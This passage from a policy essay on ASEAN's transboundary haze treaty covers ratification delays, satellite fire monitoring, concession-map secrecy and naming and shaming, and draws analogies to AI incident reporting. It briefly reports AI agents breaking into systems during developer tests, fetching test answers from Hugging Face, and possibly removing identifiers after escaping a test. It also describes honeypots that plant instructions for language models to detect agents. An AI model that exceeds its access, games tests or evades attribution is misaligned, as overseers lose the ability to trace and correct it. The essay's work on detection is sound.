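Ryu and Lee defend the design on transaction-cost grounds. Any arrangement between states takes resources to negotiate, monitor and enforce, and which one is sensible depends on the circumstances. Haze returns so often, and ties the same neighbours together so closely, that improvised deals handle it poorly. A central authority could in theory do better, but ASEAN governments would not accept one. The treaty is a middle course that sets common rules and regular meetings but leaves implementation to each government.

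This flexibility also let governments respond in ways that suited their domestic politics. Singapore passed a law against foreign companies that cause haze. Malaysia, which has business interests in Indonesian plantations, preferred quiet diplomacy. E-International Relations' *The ASEAN Way Out* makes a related argument that the ASEAN Charter's commitments to cooperation suit environmental problems well.

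The most persuasive evidence on this side comes from an earlier treaty. In 1985 ASEAN's members signed an agreement on nature conservation that experts from the International Union for Conservation of Nature had drafted. Academics admired it, but when Tay wrote in 2002, Brunei, Malaysia and Singapore had not ratified it and it had never come into force. Tay thinks it failed because it was too ambitious, including in its suggestion that one member might have to consider paying for conservation in another. The three governments never stated their reasons, so this explanation is partly guesswork. Still, two of the three were among the main victims of haze, which suggests that source states were not the only ones that disliked demanding environmental treaties.

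A stricter haze treaty might well have met the same fate, which is a good argument against having insisted on a court or compulsory compensation in 2002. It is a weaker defence of the treaty that governments actually wrote. Indonesia took more than twelve years to join even this one, so undemanding terms did not bring quick participation from the state that mattered most. Much of what the treaty lacks also had little to do with courts. In 1997 the same governments had accepted deadlines and detailed updates that were not legally binding, and they could have put these in the treaty without giving anyone power to punish states.

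Ryu and Lee compare the haze treaty with the 1991 air quality agreement between Canada and the United States. That agreement has no strict enforcement either, but it introduced long-term targets, regular reporting and joint monitoring. The haze treaty could have included all three without a court.

It is also hard to see what Ryu and Lee would count as failure. They treat each stage, from the loose plan of 1995 onwards, as the best response to the conditions of the time, and they read even the haze centre's delay as a balance between collective needs and sovereignty. Tay's position seems more useful. He thinks the ASEAN Way currently serves the environment badly and that attempts to replace it with outside models have failed, but that it can change.

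Article 21 of the haze treaty would allow ASEAN to make the treaty more precise through protocols, as governments in Europe did with their general 1979 convention on air pollution. Ryu and Lee describe many additions since 2002, including expert panels, peatland strategies and two "haze-free" roadmaps, but no protocol. The second roadmap, which ASEAN adopted in 2023, aims to eliminate transboundary haze by 2030, according to Sok, Peteru and colleagues (2024) in *Reflecting on Southeast Asia's transboundary haze response history*. The treaty itself has no measurable goal of this kind.

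## Why the main source of the smoke was the last to ratify

The haze treaty came into force on 25 November 2003, but it did not bind Indonesia, where most of the smoke begins, until 2015. All ten of ASEAN's members at the time had signed it in June 2002, but a signature only signals that a government intends to join. The treaty binds a state after it ratifies, which usually takes a vote in its legislature, and then deposits a document confirming this with ASEAN's Secretary-General. Under Article 29, the treaty came into force sixty days after any six members had deposited their documents.

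Thailand made the sixth deposit on 26 September 2003. The dates below come from ASEAN's haze website. ASEAN's legal register gives slightly different deposit dates for Myanmar (13 March 2003) and the Philippines (8 March 2010), but the order is the same.

| State | Ratified or approved | Deposited |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 13 January 2003 | 14 January 2003 |
| Malaysia | 3 December 2002 | 18 February 2003 |
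| Myanmar | 5 March 2003 | 17 March 2003 |
| Brunei | 27 February 2003 | 23 April 2003 |
| Vietnam | 24 March 2003 | 29 May 2003 |
| Thailand | 10 September 2003 | 26 September 2003 |
| Laos | 19 December 2004 | 13 July 2005 |
| Cambodia | 24 April 2006 | 9 November 2006 |
| Philippines | 1 February 2010 | 4 March 2010 |
| Indonesia | 14 October 2014 | 20 January 2015 |

Singapore, Malaysia and Brunei, which lie in the path of smoke from Sumatra and Borneo, were among the first six states to ratify. The other three are wholly or partly in the separate haze zone further north. For more than eleven years, Indonesia had no treaty duty to answer Singapore's or Malaysia's questions about its fires, even though Singapore, which has almost nothing to burn, had a duty to answer Malaysia's. During that time, Indonesia was bound only by the general no-harm rule.

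### Bargaining abroad and at home

Hurley and Lee (2020), in *Delayed ratification in environmental regimes*, explain Indonesia's delay using political scientist Robert Putnam's theory of diplomacy as a two-level game. A government negotiates with other governments, but it also needs the consent of legislators at home, who answer to voters, companies and party leaders. An agreement succeeds only if it is acceptable at both levels, so a government can sign in good faith and still fail to ratify because its parliament refuses.

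Treaties usually meet domestic opposition because they would hurt someone, but the haze treaty would have hurt hardly anyone in Indonesia. Hurley and Lee describe it as "soft" and therefore little burden on Indonesian interest groups, yet in the 2000s the ratification bill reached parliament and did not win approval. They explain that the groups that mattered had little interest in the treaty and that neighbouring governments applied little real pressure. Legislators therefore had no incentive to vote for it.

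By 2014 that had changed. Public concern about the haze had grown, and so had calls for the government to act. The palm oil industry was responding positively to international pressure. Singapore in particular had kept up the pressure and begun to back it with measures. On 16 September 2014 Indonesia's parliament unanimously approved the treaty, though Hurley and Lee call the approval symbolic.

The environmental news site Mongabay reported that more than 1,200 fires were burning in Sumatra and Kalimantan that week. The year before, smoke had pushed Singapore's pollution index to a record 401, on a scale where anything above 300 is hazardous. Singapore had also just passed the Haze Act, which lets it fine companies for fires abroad. Deni Bram, a lecturer in environmental law in Jakarta, thought Singapore's bill had driven Indonesia to act and called the ratification half-hearted. Greenpeace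 Indonesia welcomed the vote but expected it to be a "political show" as long as peatland had so little protection.

Indonesia deposited its ratification four months later, as the ASEAN Secretariat's *Indonesia Deposits Instrument of Ratification of the ASEAN Agreement* (2015) records. Under the sixty-day rule, the treaty took effect for Indonesia on 21 March 2015.

### Business interests, resentment or indifference

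Companies had an obvious interest in weak fire control. Mongabay cites a World Resources Institute finding that 66 per cent of the September 2014 fires started inside oil palm, logging and pulpwood concessions. But the treaty puts no duty on any company and lets Indonesia choose its own penalties, so companies had little reason to oppose the text itself. They may have feared that it would lead to stricter enforcement or lawsuits. The environment ministry official who assured civil servants in Riau that the treaty exposed Indonesia to no civil suit was presumably responding to a worry somebody had raised. Business opposition could explain Indonesia's change of position in 2014 only if the companies' attitude had shifted, and Hurley and Lee think it had, under pressure from abroad. This makes the influence of business hard to separate from that of foreign pressure.

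Resentment of foreign pressure is a less convincing explanation. Indonesia has treated its neighbours' interest in the fires as interference, but it faced little pressure in the 2000s, when the bill kept failing. Parliament then ratified the agreement without a dissenting vote just after Singapore had passed a law aimed at companies operating in Indonesia, when resentment should have made it most hostile.

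The best explanation is that Indonesia expected to gain very little. The treaty's heaviest duties fall on the state with the fires, while much of the benefit goes to its neighbours. Indonesians also suffer badly from the smoke, but their government did not need a treaty to put out its own fires. Mongabay noted that ratification would let Indonesia request help from other members, at a time when its disaster agency expected that year's firefighting to cost about 30 million dollars. This was only a modest incentive, because Indonesia had arranged help from Malaysia and Singapore in 1997 without a treaty.

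The Philippines also joined late, taking almost eight years. It is the only one of the ten states that sits on neither of ASEAN's two regional haze committees, so it had little to gain from the treaty and little blame to fear. Indifference can therefore lead to a long delay, but it does not always do so, since Vietnam and Myanmar joined within a year.

Hurley and Lee take a similar view of the 2000s. Their account of what changed afterwards is plausible but harder to test, because public concern, the industry's new attitude and Singapore's measures all came within a few years of one another. We can't tell from one country's vote which of them were necessary for parliament to ratify.

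### The haze centre needs six ratifications too

The 2002 treaty described the haze centre as "hereby established", and an annex gave it thirteen functions, including combining fire data, passing on requests for help, and keeping lists of experts and equipment. The ASEAN Secretariat has acted as an interim centre.

In October 2015 the parties to the treaty endorsed Indonesia's offer to host the permanent centre. President Joko Widodo inaugurated it in September 2023 during the opening ceremony of an ASEAN summit in Jakarta, according to *ASEAN agree to establish transboundary haze coordination and control centre*. ASEAN's members did not sign the agreement to set it up until 27 May 2025. In August 2026, The Star's *Haze puts cooperation to the test* mentioned another launch that year and reported that the centre was still not fully operational.

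Governments did not strengthen the centre in these years. The text published by ASEAN (2025) lists the same thirteen functions as the 2002 text, almost word for word. The new articles mostly deal with staff, money and legal status. Members' contributions are still voluntary. The centre must keep data from a government confidential unless that government agrees in writing to release it. It must also work within each member's laws and, as before, can help in an emergency only on request.

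In October 2026, Indonesia declined Singapore's offer of firefighting assistance, according to CNA's *Singapore to push for stronger action against haze as 2027 ASEAN chair* (2026). A working haze centre could have relayed the offer, but it would have had no power to make Indonesia accept it.

Like the treaty, the 2025 agreement takes effect sixty days after the sixth country deposits its ratification. On 4 November 2026, Ina Krisnamurthi, an Indonesian foreign ministry official, said only Vietnam had done so (Antara News, *Indonesia pushes haze coordination center ratification at ASEAN Summit*, 2026). Malaysia's ratification reached the ASEAN Secretariat on 14 November (EconoTimes, *ASEAN Leaders Discuss Business Activity Linked to Fire-Related Haze*, 2026). Singapore's environment minister, Grace Fu, had promised on 3 November to ratify "in the next few days" (See, *Singapore to ratify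 Asean haze coordination centre agreement*, 2026), but EconoTimes had no confirmation two weeks later that Singapore had ratified.

On 17 November, two of the six documents were confirmed to have arrived, or three if Singapore had kept to its timetable. Even if all the missing documents had arrived that day, the agreement could not have taken effect before mid-January 2027, months after the usual fire season.

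Indonesia now wants the other states to ratify quickly, although by Krisnamurthi's count it had not deposited a ratification itself. The centre already has a secretariat in Jakarta, and Krisnamurthi told reporters that there was no point in opening a centre that did not operate. She expected it to be a "game-changer" for the haze treaty. Indonesia made ratification a priority for the ASEAN summit in Manila that month, and it is also pressing for a regional monitoring system that dates from 2013.

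At the summit, the leaders encouraged members to prioritise ratification, according to Interaksyon's *Indonesia president conveys apology to Singapore, Malaysia over wildfire haze* (2026). Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, plans to make opening the centre a top priority, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Singapour accélère la création d'un centre de coordination de l'ASEAN* (2026).

This second delay also helps test the explanations for the first. Six states deposited their ratifications of the haze treaty within sixteen months of its signing, while only two or three had done so for the centre's agreement after more than seventeen months. Singapore took seven months to join the treaty but more than seventeen to join the centre's agreement, although its Ministry of Sustainability and the Environment, in an *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Transboundary Haze*, declared strong support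 for getting the centre running. Plantation companies and wounded pride are unlikely to explain Singapore's delay. Low priority is a better explanation, especially as Malaysia and Singapore acted only during Indonesia's most intense wildfires in eleven years.

### Thresholds that ignore who causes the harm

A threshold that counts states gives every ratification the same weight, whether the state causes most of the harm or none of it. This made it too easy to bring the haze treaty into force, because six members could do it without Indonesia. A threshold of six may be too high for the haze centre, however. Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand make up the committee for the southern haze zone, where the centre would have the most work. Even if all five ratified, they would still need a sixth state from outside the committee.

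Negotiators of other treaties have made entry into force depend on ratification by the states that cause the problem. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including developed countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of all developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to join, the protocol could not meet the emissions threshold without Russia, and it came into force more than seven years after governments adopted it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology. It has never come into force because several of them have not ratified it.

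A similar rule for haze would have given Indonesia's parliament a veto. The treaty would have had no conference of the parties and no fund until 2015, and Indonesia might not have joined any sooner. A simple count of ratifications is probably better for a treaty that mostly sets up meetings and exchanges of information. But when governments announce that such a treaty is in force, the public may wrongly assume that it covers the main source of the harm.

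An AI agreement could easily create that impression. Suppose six ASEAN states with no frontier developers ratified a treaty requiring members to report serious AI incidents to each other. The treaty would be in force, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, would not have to report anything under it. Their absence would also be harder to remedy than Indonesia's was, because Indonesia belonged to ASEAN and had signed the haze treaty, so its neighbours could ask at every regional meeting when it would ratify.

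Requiring the United States and China to ratify first would give each a veto, which they might use for decades. Smaller states would do better to start without them. They could agree on contact points and a common form for incident reports, and leave the treaty open to states outside the region. But if Hurley and Lee are right about Indonesia, leaving the treaty open will not be enough. Indonesia's parliament ratified after years of pressure, and only once Singapore had passed a law that could cost companies money.

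## Monitoring without inspectors

The haze treaty gives nobody the right to inspect an Indonesian plantation, but a satellite can measure heat on the ground without anyone's consent. Fire monitoring has therefore depended less than most of the haze regime on Indonesia's cooperation or on the unfinished haze centre. Singapore's weather service hosts the ASEAN Specialised Meteorological Centre (ASMC), which monitors the fires. ASEAN founded the ASMC in 1993 to cover weather and climate, assigned it to monitor fires and smoke in the southern part of the region in 1995, and extended this task to the north in 2002 (Lim 2026, *Harnessing Satellite and Geospatial Data for Fire and Haze Monitoring*).

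### From heat to a warning

ASMC takes its hotspot counts from NOAA-20, an American satellite that passes over the region once each day and once each night. A sensor on board measures infrared radiation from the ground, and software marks unusually hot patches as hotspots. Japanese and South Korean satellites, which stay above the same part of the Earth, cover the hours in between. Their images are less detailed but arrive far more often, so forecasters can follow moving smoke and find fires that cloud hid when NOAA-20 passed.

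The software also scores each hotspot from 0 to 100 per cent for how likely it is to be a real fire. Lim explains that ASMC checked these scores against sharper satellite images and sorted hotspots into high, moderate and low confidence. The ASMC website shows all the hotspots, but only the high-confidence counts go to ASEAN's haze meetings.

Forecasters then add wind, rain and air-quality readings, and a computer model estimates where the smoke will drift. ASMC sends its conclusion to governments as an alert level.

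| ASMC level | Meaning | Southern region in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No smoke haze crossing borders | Before the dry season |
| 1 | Dry season | From 10 July |
| 2 | Increasing risk of haze crossing borders | From 3 August, and again from 29 October |
| 3 | High risk of severe haze crossing borders | From 26 August |

For the two highest levels, forecasters look for high hotspot counts on two consecutive days with dense smoke plumes, persistent dry weather, and winds blowing towards neighbouring countries. They also consider how far the haze already extends. In 2016, a Level 2 alert for Kalimantan followed more than 150 hotspots on each of two days (Malay Mail, 2016). Recent alerts do not follow a fixed hotspot count. ASMC's *Alert Levels* logs a Level 2 alert in July 2025 after counts of 79 and 65 in Sumatra, and a Level 3 alert for northern mainland Southeast Asia in March 2026 with about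 3,000 hotspots a day.

Hotspot counts matter less to ASMC's alert level than smoke and wind. When ASMC raised the southern region to Level 2 on 3 August 2026, it had counted 211 and 382 hotspots in Sumatra and Kalimantan on the two days before. *Activation of Alert Level 3 for the Southern ASEAN Region* (ASMC, 2026), issued three weeks later, gave figures of 352 and 271. The number of hotspots had hardly changed, but dense smoke was now drifting north across the border from West Kalimantan.

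ASEAN has a separate scale for what governments should do about the fires. ASEAN's *Alert Levels and Trigger Points* sets out four stages:

- **Prevention and preparedness** begins before the dry season. Governments circulate fire-danger maps, patrol risky areas and manage water levels in peat.
- **First alert** applies in dry weather, with scattered fires and a medium score on the Fire Weather Index, which uses weather data to estimate how intensely a fire would burn. Ground crews start work, and governments report weekly.
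- **Second alert** requires an extreme score on that index, many more hotspots with visible smoke, unhealthy air in the source state, a risk to health and the environment, and winds and a smoke model that point across a border. The source state declares a national emergency response, sends aircraft and reports daily.
- **Third alert** applies when dense smoke has spread across borders and the air is unhealthy in the wider region. Governments activate the procedure for joint emergency response and call in a panel of ASEAN experts.

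Under ASEAN's (2023) operating procedure, governments promise only their "best efforts" to take these actions, in line with their own policies. Each national monitoring centre fills in a situation report every Monday in the dry season, and every day when the haze is bad. The ASEAN Secretariat, standing in for the haze centre, combines the reports and sends them to governments. The form has spaces for a fire's coordinates, size, type and cause, and for the crews at work, but not for the landholder's name. The combined reports are password-protected, so the public can see where the heat is but can't read what governments have told each other about it.

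The 2026 haze spread despite advance warning. ASMC's *Review of Regional Haze Situation for October 2026* (2026) records that the southern region had been at Level 3 for seven weeks when satellites photographed smoke over Singapore, peninsular Malaysia and much of Borneo on 14 October.

### Errors in the counts

Peat fires are the hardest for satellites to monitor because smouldering ground is cooler than open flame. NASA (2026) estimates that in good daytime conditions, the type of sensor on NOAA-20 can detect a flaming fire of about 20 square metres at its highest resolution, but a partly smouldering fire has to cover about 100 square metres. Hotspot counts are therefore likely to miss many small, smoky peat fires.

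Thick smoke can also obscure a fire or make it look weaker, and the software ignores areas under thick cloud, according to CIRA's *VIIRS Active Fire Quick Guide* (2022). A falling fire count during severe haze may mean that the fires are going out or that the satellite can no longer detect them. Solar panels, gas flares and sunlight glinting off ponds can cause false alarms.

Different satellites also produce different fire totals for the same day. NASA's *VIIRS I-Band 375 m Active Fire Data* explains that VIIRS detects small fires better than MODIS, the older sensor, so two governments could honestly quote very different numbers. ASMC avoids part of this problem by using the same satellite for year-to-year comparisons. It is also developing maps of burnt land, which could reveal fires the satellite missed, though they will show overall trends rather than exact boundaries.

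None of these errors is serious enough to explain the worst disagreements between governments. CSIS's *Extinguishing a Point of Contention* recounts that in 2023 Malaysia complained of haze from Indonesia, and Indonesian officials replied that they had detected none beyond their borders. ASMC raised an alert for Sumatra on 29 September that year, after 241 and 145 hotspots on consecutive days and dense smoke over parts of the island. Regional monitoring made Indonesia's position harder to believe, but ASMC had no power to settle the dispute. National monitoring was also unfinished. Sok and colleagues report that speakers at a policy meeting in July 2023 still listed it as a challenge.

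### The dispute over concession maps

A hotspot gives only coordinates, so an investigator who wants to name a company also needs a map of who holds the land. Even with the map, a fire near a boundary may be in the neighbouring concession, because the coordinates mark the centre of a hot patch.

Singapore developed a computer system in 2012 to do this matching. It overlaid hotspots on detailed satellite pictures and concession maps, and cost 100,000 Singapore dollars, according to Eco-Business' *Haze*. The main political difficulty was getting the maps.

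In July 2013, after the region's worst haze since 1997, environment ministers from Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand met in Kuala Lumpur. Singapore wanted official maps published so the public could pressure companies. Indonesia and Malaysia resisted, citing legal concerns, and the ministers settled on sharing maps between governments "case-by-case", according to The Nation's *Maps showing hotspots a sticking point for haze bloc* (2013). The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, objected in its *STATEMENT* that this would keep the maps from the public. ASEAN's leaders approved the system in October on the same terms, according to Singapore's *Joint Press Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2013).

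Six months later it was still not running. In April 2014 ministers acknowledged that the difficulty of sharing maps was the reason (IISD, 2014). Indonesian officials told journalists that their law prohibited sharing and that Indonesia had no reference map to check its concession maps against. In July 2015 Singapore's environment minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, blamed the legal systems of both Indonesia and Malaysia for the delay. *Singapore upset by RI's haze* (Jong, 2015) reports that his Indonesian counterpart, Siti Nurbaya Bakar, replied that some documents had to stay secret and that officials had to verify the rest first.

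Indonesia broadened its refusal that September. *RI refuses Singapore's help in forest fires* (Jong, 2015) reported that Nur Masripatin, a senior environment official, said Indonesia could not tell even another government whose concession a hotspot was in, because that would amount to disclosing a classified map. Indonesia had joined the haze treaty six months earlier, but the treaty's duty to answer requests was so vague that Masripatin could withhold the most useful piece of information without clearly breaking the treaty.

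Indonesia's most reasonable objection to sharing the maps was that they might be inaccurate. A faulty map could lead a neighbour to accuse the wrong company. But Indonesia could have shared the maps with a warning and corrected them as companies complained. Balthasar Kambuaya, Indonesia's environment minister in 2013, also argued that publication would harm companies' competitiveness. This is less persuasive, because a plantation of several thousand hectares is visible from space and rivals almost certainly know about it already. The secrecy law was a real obstacle for officials, but Indonesia's parliament could have changed it.

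Ministers probably also worried, though they mentioned it less, that Singapore could use a map to pursue companies under the Haze Act. Faizal Parish, who advised an ASEAN peatland project, told Jong that people feared Singapore would become the environmental police for Asia. If Indonesia shared that fear, it was withholding evidence from a possible prosecutor, and better maps would not have removed the objection.

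Without concession maps, the monitoring system that Indonesia now wants would add little to what ASMC already publishes.

### Maps from outside government

Independent groups began monitoring the fires without waiting for the governments to agree. By September 2014 the World Resources Institute had enough maps to calculate that most of that month's fires had started inside concessions. Nusantara Atlas, a mapping project, now provides much more detail by tracing burnt land from satellite images and comparing it with concession boundaries. Rainforest Action Network's *Connecting the Banks and Investors linked to Indonesia's fires and haze crisis* (2026) uses this data to examine five concessions. In one, a palm oil concession in West Kalimantan, it reports 4,473 hectares of burnt land and signs that a fire had started inside the boundary.

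Other groups have produced their own lists. Greenpeace matched fires in August and September 2026 to concessions associated with three companies, which disputed the findings, according to *Two S'pore-listed palm oil firms named in Greenpeace report* (Goh, 2026). *Indonesian NGO identifies 21 Malaysian-linked firms in forest fires behind haze crisis* (Morden, 2026) reports that the Indonesian environmental group Walhi linked 21 firms with Malaysian ties to the fires, although Malaysia's government had maintained that no Malaysian firms were involved.

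In October 2026, Singapore's authorities used concession maps, satellite images and public information to trace fires to ten Indonesian firms, according to Hamzah's *Which are the 10 Indonesian firms issued notices under Singapore's haze law?* (2026). Whether or not Indonesia supplied the maps, its secrecy no longer kept these companies from being identified.

A map may not identify who is responsible for a fire. Rainforest Action Network acknowledges that burnt land does not show who lit the fire, which may have spread from a neighbour's field. CNA's *Kenneth Tiong on Transboundary Haze Pollution (Amendment) Bill* (2026) reports that Tiong, a Singaporean MP, told parliament that smallholders own about half of the land cleared by burning. A concession map does not name them. The name on a licence also does not always reveal who controls the company. CNA's *Southeast Asia haze* (2026) reports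 that Singapore had to order ten firms registered there to disclose their links to Indonesian plantations.

These gaps matter most in court, where satellite evidence has to meet a higher standard. The maps are good enough for deciding which company to question first.

### Who can detect an AI incident from outside

The NOAA-20 satellite covers all plantations equally, whether or not their owners cooperate. No instrument can observe AI systems this way, so outsiders without access to a developer's logs have to work from whatever traces an agent leaves elsewhere.

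Victims can watch their own systems for intruders, as Hugging Face did, and they hold evidence that nobody else has. But they see only their own part of an incident, and some notice nothing, as happened in Anthropic's tests. They may also keep quiet because an intrusion is embarrassing, particularly if they have customers to reassure.

Independent researchers can search many public websites at once for signs of agents at work, such as thousands of odd edits to one site. They found OpenAI's agents on the German programmers' site this way. GovAI also mentions agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone can read the changes. This method can take months, and it misses whatever agents do inside private networks, where the most serious damage is likely to occur.

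Researchers can also set up a honeypot, a decoy server with no legitimate users, so anyone using it is an intruder. To tell an AI agent from an ordinary hacking program, the operator can hide an instruction on the server that a language model might follow and a simple program would ignore. Honeypots are the closest equivalent to a satellite because they need no help from developers. ASEAN governments could run them on their own territory and pool the results, much as ASMC pools fire data, without asking anything about another state's internal affairs. But a honeypot detects only agents that come across it. OpenAI's models went to Hugging Face for the answers to a particular test, and would probably never have reached a decoy in Singapore.

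Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, examine what models can do and tend to do, often before release and usually with the developer's cooperation. They have exposed some incidents, but their tests mostly measure risk, as the fire-danger index does for peat fires, and someone else has to detect actual incidents. An institute can also miss models that a developer uses only internally, and a model may behave differently once people give it other tools and tasks.

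Public databases collect cases that others have found. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, usually a link to a news story, and its editors decide whether it describes an incident and group reports of the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan the news for AI harms and sort the articles into events. Editors work more slowly than software and cover far fewer articles, but they make fewer classification mistakes and can catch a misleading story.

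Both databases largely measure what journalists write about. They could not record Anthropic's break-ins until the company disclosed them, and they will probably miss a scam reported only in a village newspaper in Laos. They rarely include near misses. A rise in the totals may mean more harm or only more press interest. The two databases also count differently, much as two satellites do. The databases are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, but not how often.

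Even used together, these methods leave a large gap where agents act inside private systems and the victim notices nothing. Only the developer, or a company that supplies its computing power, is likely to have evidence of such cases. Requiring companies to report them could fill part of the gap, but only if the companies have noticed them.

### AI's missing concession map

Suppose a company in Jakarta notices an intruder and suspects an AI agent. It traces the network address in its records to a cloud provider abroad, which knows who rented the machine. If that customer used a developer's paid service, the developer has a record of what the model did, but no developer has one if the customer ran an open-weight model on the rented machine. The account may also have been stolen, in which case its registered user is another victim.

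Identifying the model therefore does not identify the operator, meaning the person or organisation that set the agent to work. Even the operator's identity may not settle which government should act, as with the fake dating agency in Cambodia. An investigator may have to work through records from several companies in several countries before knowing which government to contact.

GovAI recommends that governments require more reliable attribution of agents and specify which data developers must preserve. Agents could make attribution more reliable by sending a signed identifier with each request, like a number plate, which a website could check with the company that issued it. Criminals would omit the identifier, but the best-documented break-ins of 2026 came from established developers running tests, and with an identifier Hugging Face would have known immediately which developer to contact.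 The developer would have to attach the identifier at the edge of its own network, beyond the agent's control, because an agent that escapes a test may also remove its identifier.

Data preservation would help when there is no identifier. A victim could send a developer the time of an intrusion and the addresses involved, and the developer could search its logs and say whether its model was responsible. Indonesia refused to answer the equivalent question about a single hotspot in 2015. Developers could object on similar grounds, citing trade secrets and their customers' privacy, but a yes or no about one intrusion reveals little about anyone else. The duty to answer would need to be in law before the incident. ASEAN approved its haze system in 2013 without settling whether secrecy laws allowed governments to supply the maps, then spent years arguing about it.

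If a developer wrongly answered no, there would still be no easy way to check. Indonesia's secrecy became much less effective because outsiders could photograph the plantations from orbit and draw the maps themselves, but satellite images can't show a developer's customer accounts.

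## Naming and shaming governments and companies

Once outsiders could match fires to concessions, they could also name the companies that held those concessions. Naming and shaming means publicly accusing someone so that other people's disapproval pushes them to change. It matters for haze because the treaty has no penalties.

Shaming should work when three conditions are all met. The accusation must be credible to people who have no stake in the dispute. It must identify someone who could have acted differently. And the target must depend on the people who hear it, such as voters, customers or lenders, because disapproval from anyone else does the target little harm.

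ASEAN's customs discourage governments from shaming each other, but the principle of non-interference does not extend to private companies. By 2026 Singapore was treating governments and companies very differently.

### The quarrels of 2013 and 2015

In June 2013, when smoke pushed Singapore's pollution index to a record high, Singapore publicly pressed Indonesia to act. Agung Laksono, the Indonesian minister coordinating the response, retorted that Singapore was behaving like a child. Within days, President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono apologised to Singapore and Malaysia.

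Ministers then agreed to share concession maps, and Indonesia's parliament ratified the haze treaty in September 2014. Hurley and Lee attribute the vote partly to foreign pressure. But Indonesia withheld the maps, and severe haze returned in 2015.

The second quarrel, in 2015, went worse. Jusuf Kalla, then Indonesia's vice-president, said the neighbours complained about one month of haze but never thanked Indonesia for eleven months of clean air (Abdullah 2026, *Singapore appreciates efforts by Prabowo and his administration to solve haze issue*). K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's foreign minister, complained publicly about shocking statements from senior Indonesians. That September Indonesia refused Singapore's help with the fires and hardened its position on the maps. It accepted foreign help in October, but by then the smoke was making many Indonesians ill, so the neighbours' complaints may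 have had little to do with that decision.

In both years the target was obvious and the accusation was credible, since anyone could see the satellite images. The audience was the weak point, because Indonesian politicians do not need Singaporean votes, and a scolding from a small, rich neighbour lets them defend national pride.

### Malaysia and Singapore in 2026

At the start of the 2026 haze season, Malaysia did not accuse any country. On 21 August its environment minister, Arthur Joseph Kurup, sent ASEAN's secretary-general an official message about the haze. In a statement the next day, he urged all members to watch hotspots and enforce limits on burning, and said the fires were still under control within each country's borders. The Straits Times' *Malaysia urges ASEAN action as haze worsens air quality* (2026) reports that eleven areas of Malaysia had unhealthy air that morning. Because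 Malaysia's appeal was addressed to every member, it put little pressure on any one of them. By early September Malaysia wanted tougher ASEAN action, but experts doubted the region could be free of haze by 2030 without stronger enforcement, according to CNA's *Malaysia wants tougher ASEAN action on haze, but bloc faces familiar obstacles* (2026).

In October the smoke closed Malaysian schools. Lim Guan Eng, a Malaysian MP, urged the government to consider suing Indonesia if it would not cooperate with a permanent ASEAN firefighting force (AsiaOne's *Lim Guan Eng urges Malaysia to sue Indonesia over haze* (2026)). The foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, ruled out legal action because it "would mean we were prepared to sever relations", and treated even a diplomatic note as a last resort. Malaysia would instead submit a "non-paper", an informal discussion document, to ASEAN's meetings, according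 to The Straits Times' *Malaysia has no plans to take legal action or issue diplomatic note* (2026).

Malaysia had another reason to be careful, because defending its own companies left it poorly placed to accuse its neighbour of protecting polluters. The Straits Times reported on 16 October that two Malaysian ministers said most of the fires were outside Malaysian firms' concessions. One of them, Fahmi Fadzil, acknowledged that a fire had spread to a Malaysian-owned plantation but said it had started elsewhere.

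*Regional fallout grows as Indonesia rejects disaster status* (The Star, 2026) reports complaints at home and abroad about Indonesia's refusal to declare the fires a national disaster. On 10 October Syahganda Nainggolan, head of the government's communications agency, answered the neighbours by repeating a version of Kalla's argument: "When there is no haze, we send oxygen" (also reported in AsiaOne's *'We send oxygen too'*, 2026). This time many people criticised the remark online, and a Jakarta Post headline described Indonesians apologising for the haze themselves and urging foreign pressure.

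Those Indonesians were a more promising audience than foreign ministers, because a president needs the support of people at home. Foreign criticism may do the most good when it strengthens people in the source state who already want what the critics want.

Shanmugam, by now Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, took care not to attack Indonesia's president. On 19 October he called the oxygen remark disappointing but praised President Prabowo Subianto for directives against burning peat, for accepting foreign help and for replacing the head of the disaster agency. Singapore deserves little credit for that last change, since Prabowo had removed the man a day after police arrested the man's brother for alleged corruption. Shanmugam blamed companies that broke Indonesian rules, and pointed out that Indonesians suffered most.

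Three days later, Indonesian politicians and their counterparts in Malaysia and Singapore were again arguing publicly over who was responsible and what part foreign corporate interests had played (Lai, *Haze crisis debate heats up ahead of ASEAN summit*, 2026). But the governments could at least cooperate on dealing with companies. On 27 October the foreign ministers of Indonesia and Singapore, who were also at odds over gas, announced plans for a task force to hold businesses to account, according to The Star's *Indonesian, Singapore foreign ministers meet amid spat over haze, gas* (2026). Indonesia also promised to keep cooperating with Singapore despite their differences (The Star, *Indonesia and Singapore agree to strengthen cooperation on regional haze*, 2026).

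A Malaysian minister told parliament in November that Malaysia was staying diplomatic while Singapore had taken a different stance, and that it wanted methods that led to real prevention and enforcement (Dzulkarnain 2026, *'Different' stance from Singapore*). There is some evidence that diplomacy worked, since Malaysia's foreign minister announced on 7 October that Prabowo had accepted Malaysia's offer of firefighting help, according to Abdullah. But Singapore sent its first notices to companies only on 16 October, so this tells us little about which approach works better, and by mid-October the smoke was too thick for Malaysia's helicopters to fly. Singapore's approach produced only a promise to set up the task force.

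### The apology in Manila

On 15 November 2026, Prabowo apologised to Singapore and Malaysia at the ASEAN summit in Manila for "any impact" the fires may have had on their people, according to Interaksyon. He promised further action against companies and a new body for preventing forest fires. The palace statement also reported that 16 firefighters had died and that Indonesia had lost two helicopters in almost four months of fires (CNA's *Indonesia President Prabowo apologises to Singapore, Malaysia over transboundary haze* (2026)).

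The president's apology was cautious and late, coming after ASMC, the regional weather centre, had lowered its alert for the southern region on 29 October. Still, a president who apologises to neighbouring countries can't easily maintain that haze is a domestic problem in which they have no say. Hanung (2026), in *RI apologizes to ASEAN for haze*, notes that the leaders had met to discuss stronger enforcement against polluters across borders. That would have been a delicate subject if Indonesia had still treated all discussion of its fires as interference.

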